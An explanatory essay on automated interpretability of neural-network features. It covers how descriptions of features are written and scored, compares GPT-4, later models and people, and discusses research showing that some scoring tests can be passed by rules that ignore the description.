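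The smallest part of a neural network is a neuron, a unit whose activity rises and falls with the input. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to describe, so researchers often describe features instead. A feature is a pattern of activity across many neurons, also called a direction, that ideally responds to just one thing. A program called a sparse autoencoder finds features by expressing the network's activity as a combination of a few patterns from a list of thousands.

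### Writing and scoring a description

To describe a feature, researchers run a large amount of text through the network and pick out the passages that make the feature fire most strongly. A person or a language model reads these passages and writes down what they have in common. A second reader, usually another language model, uses the description to predict how strongly the feature will fire on each word of some new passages. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the recorded activity, so 1 is perfect and 0 means the description was no help.

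He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, give an example from Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. Their own program described one feature as responding to film titles that include the word "Hates". GPT-5 described it as responding to third-person singular verbs that end in "-s". Both descriptions fit the word "hates", but a test can tell them apart. The snippets and numbers below are invented, with one number for each snippet instead of one for each word:

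| Snippet | Recorded activity | Predicted from "film titles with 'Hates'" | Predicted from "verbs ending in -s" |
|---|---|---|---|
| We watched *Everyone Hates Rain* | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| *She Hates Trains* won a prize | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| My brother hates broccoli | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| She signs the letter | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| He walks home | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| They enjoyed *Summer Rain* | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The film description scores 0.98 and the verb description 0.36. The two would have scored the same if the test had left out the examples about the brother, the letter and the walk home. A good test therefore needs near misses, which are examples where a wrong description leads to wrong predictions.

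In the real case, a language model wrote new texts from each description. A text listing imaginary films such as *She Hates Paris* made the feature fire at more than four times its highest recorded level. A sentence about an analyst who checks figures and signs a report didn't make it fire at all.

### GPT-4 and human contractors in 2023

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this way of scoring in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (May 2023). They had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model. GPT-4 also made the predictions. Human contractors wrote descriptions for comparison.

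GPT-4's descriptions of neurons scored low. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) report an average of 0.147 for the neurons in one layer in their course notes, *Automated Interpretability*. Only about one neuron in 300 had a description that scored 0.8 or more, and OpenAI calls most of those neurons "not very interesting" in its summary, also titled *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. OpenAI also reports there that GPT-4 gave worse explanations than people did.

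The lead of the human-written descriptions is convincing in one respect, since GPT-4 made the predictions and might have been expected to do better with its own wording. But GPT-4's descriptions averaged about 0.15, and a description doesn't have to be good to score higher than that. The human descriptions in the main comparison also came from contractors. Researchers on the team wrote some, but only as an early baseline.

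The low scores may be due as much to the neurons as to GPT-4. Nobody can write a short, accurate description of a neuron that responds to several unrelated things, and OpenAI suggests that some neurons may represent concepts that people have no words for. When the team searched for easily described directions instead of using individual neurons, the average score rose to 0.718. GPT-4 was also worse than people at making the predictions, according to Atkinson and Feucht, so some accurate descriptions may have scored too low.

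### Later comparisons with people

The human lead shrank or disappeared in later studies. In one of two that Atkinson and Feucht describe, a program called SASC had GPT-3 summarise the phrases that most strongly activated features of BERT, and its descriptions scored higher than human ones. The score measured how strongly a feature responded to text that the same model had written from the description, which may have put human wording at a disadvantage.

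The other study tested MAIA, a system that lets GPT-4V run its own experiments on image networks. It can generate a picture, edit it and check whether the network's activity changes. The people whose descriptions were compared with MAIA's had the same instructions and tools. The researchers built artificial neurons whose correct descriptions they knew, and human judges slightly preferred MAIA's descriptions to the human ones.

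EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, also reports that language models' descriptions are similar to people's. It estimates that describing 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost about $1,300 with an open model. A person spending five minutes on each feature would need about 60 years of full-time work. Even if experts wrote somewhat better descriptions, having them describe a whole network would be impractical.

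*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 people with Gemma, an open model from Google, on two features of an image network. One feature responded to branches in bird photographs and the other to water. Participants saw five photographs divided into 16 squares, each marked with the feature's activity, and described what the feature responded to. They then predicted the activity in each square of ten more photographs. Gemma did the same with written captions instead of pictures.

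People's predictions had an average correlation with the recorded activity of 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water, compared with 0.66 and 0.88 for Gemma's. But most participants had correctly identified branches and water and found only the predictions hard, so Gemma may have been better at predicting, not at describing. Chiaburu and colleagues could have separated the two by having Gemma predict from the human descriptions and people predict from Gemma's. They also don't report whether the participants knew anything about neural networks.

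More detailed descriptions seem to have helped. Six of the 20 test photographs didn't activate the feature at all. The seven participants who recognised all or nearly all of these had written more detailed descriptions than the others.

These studies suggest that people no longer have the clear advantage they had over GPT-4 in 2023. The studies are weaker evidence about experts, because a 25-minute survey leaves little time to investigate a feature. It would be more informative to compare the best current models with experienced interpretability researchers who have time to run experiments.

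### Human readers of machine descriptions

He and colleagues tested whether people could use machine descriptions. Three annotators read a description of a feature and two texts with similar content, one that activated the feature strongly and one that didn't activate it at all. They had to pick the text that activated it. Each annotator judged 50 features, so guessing would have given about 25 right answers.

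| Source of the descriptions | Average number correct out of 50 |
|---|---|
| SAEExplainer | 43.67 |
| Claude | 40.67 |
| GPT | 37.33 |
| Activation Oracles, models trained to answer questions about a network's activity | 31.67 |
| Neuronpedia, a public website for looking up features | 31.00 |

Neuronpedia's default descriptions come from GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model. Using Claude instead closed about three-quarters of the gap to SAEExplainer, so the quality of the language model probably accounts for much of the difference.

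SAEExplainer's training may account for the rest. The researchers add a feature's direction to the internal activity of SAEExplainer, a language model, and ask it to describe the feature without showing it example passages. During training, it wrote six descriptions of each feature, and another model wrote four short texts from each description. The researchers measured how strongly these texts activated the feature, and trained SAEExplainer to prefer the description that did best over one that sounded plausible but did worse. Shu and colleagues' training on readers' decisions worked in a similar way.

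*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also generates descriptions from the direction alone. A person couldn't do this, because the direction is just a list of numbers. A language model compared these descriptions with Neuronpedia's and judged that they agreed for 52 to 81 per cent of features, depending on the test set. But Meng and colleagues point out that Neuronpedia's descriptions are not established truth, so when the two disagree, either could be wrong.

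Ordinary readers may not be able to judge descriptions of technical features. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, 2026) used crowd workers to rate descriptions, and suggests that specialised concepts may require experts. *Explanations that Transfer* (Bouchacourt and Brison, 2026) recruited five experts in medicine, though not in neural networks. They read descriptions, written by Google's MedGemma model, of 30 features of a system that searches medical literature. Each description came with one passage, and the experts rated from 1 to 4 how likely the passage was to activate the feature. Their average ratings classified 27 of the 30 passages correctly. The other three passages activated their features but were classified as not activating them.

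These conditions were favourable because Bouchacourt and Brison chose the 30 features from the 60 with the best automatic scores, out of thousands in the system. Averaging five people's ratings also cancels out some individual mistakes, so a single doctor would probably do worse. In the automatic tests, a list of characteristic words from the activating texts helped a model predict activity about as well as MedGemma's descriptions did (correlations of 0.439 and 0.440, respectively). The list for the bone feature, "bone, osteomyelitis, cells, bone grafts, recognised", is less pleasant to read than a sentence.

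Descriptions of features can also help explain a decision. One query was about the laboratory monitoring newborns need when they take retinoids, a group of drugs related to vitamin A. The system ranked a passage about acne patients fourth and a passage containing the answer 23rd. The features for "laboratory", "retinoids" and "surveillance" favoured the acne passage, and only "infant health" favoured the right one. A doctor can see that the system gave too little weight to the patients' age. The explanation is incomplete, though, because these four features accounted for 53 per cent of the acne passage's match with the query and 35 per cent of the other passage's.

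Neither He and colleagues nor Bouchacourt and Brison included descriptions written by people. Their results show that readers can use machine descriptions, but not whether an expert's descriptions would have helped more.

### A rule that never reads the description

Most descriptions are never tested on human readers. Researchers have language models score them instead. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) found that a simple rule that doesn't use the description can do better than the models on some of these tests.

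One such test is fuzzing, a cheaper method from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). The scorer reads a description and a snippet with some words marked, then decides whether the marked words fit the description. In snippets that activate the feature, the marks show where it fired strongly. In the other snippets, a program places a fixed number of marks at random, usually more than the activating snippets have. In tests of GPT-2 features stored on Neuronpedia, activating snippets averaged 1.9 marks and the others averaged 3.6.

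Suppose the program puts four marks in every snippet that doesn't activate the feature. Chen's rule is to answer "no" for any snippet with four marks and "yes" for the rest. Across 500 features, this kind of rule had a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models and 0.5 for guessing. Chen had to supply the number of marks the program used, but a similar rule that used only the visible marks scored 0.902 on 500 new features, compared with 0.844 for the language models.

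For each neuron, OpenAI's 2023 data files listed the five most strongly activating passages first, so the order was a clue to the neuron's activity. A rule based only on this order had a correlation of 0.227 with the recorded activity of 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions.

The language models probably weren't using the number of marks. Chen checked two of them and neither followed this clue, and removing the clues from the marks didn't change the accuracy of the one model tested that way. The descriptions also carried some information. In a test with more natural snippets, a model's predictions correlated with the recorded activity at 0.331 when it was given the right descriptions and at 0.013 when the descriptions were shuffled. But a high score on the original tests is weak evidence that a description is good, because a rule that ignores the description can score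 higher.

This casts doubt on claims that machine descriptions are as good as human ones, but doesn't refute them. A scorer that relied on the clues would give similar scores to good and bad descriptions, so a tie is weak evidence of parity. Findings that one kind does better are less affected. If a scorer judges both kinds on the same snippets, the clues are the same for both and are unlikely to explain the difference. Chen doesn't show that any published ranking is wrong, and OpenAI's finding that contractors did better than GPT-4 still stands. To establish parity, researchers should show that both kinds of description lead to better predictions than any rule that ignores them, and that shuffling the descriptions removes the advantage. The annotators in He and colleagues' study must have used the descriptions to some extent, since their results varied so much with who or what had written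 them.

Even a fair test of this kind measures only whether a description predicts when a feature fires. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. The neuron might make the network start the next word with a capital letter, or help it count sentences. The description "fires on full stops" would get a perfect score in either case.

To find out what a feature does, researchers have to change its activity and see how the output changes. He and colleagues amplified one feature at a time while a model was writing. They then gave a language model the feature's description and three sets of text, one produced by amplifying that feature and two by amplifying random features. The language model had to choose the set that matched the description, so guessing would be right a third of the time. In one layer of Llama 3.1, SAEExplainer's descriptions led to the right choice for 76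 per cent of features. In a middle layer of a larger model, Gemma 2 27B, descriptions from each of the five sources led to the right choice for between 33 and 40 per cent. A researcher who used those descriptions to change the model's behaviour would often get an unexpected result.
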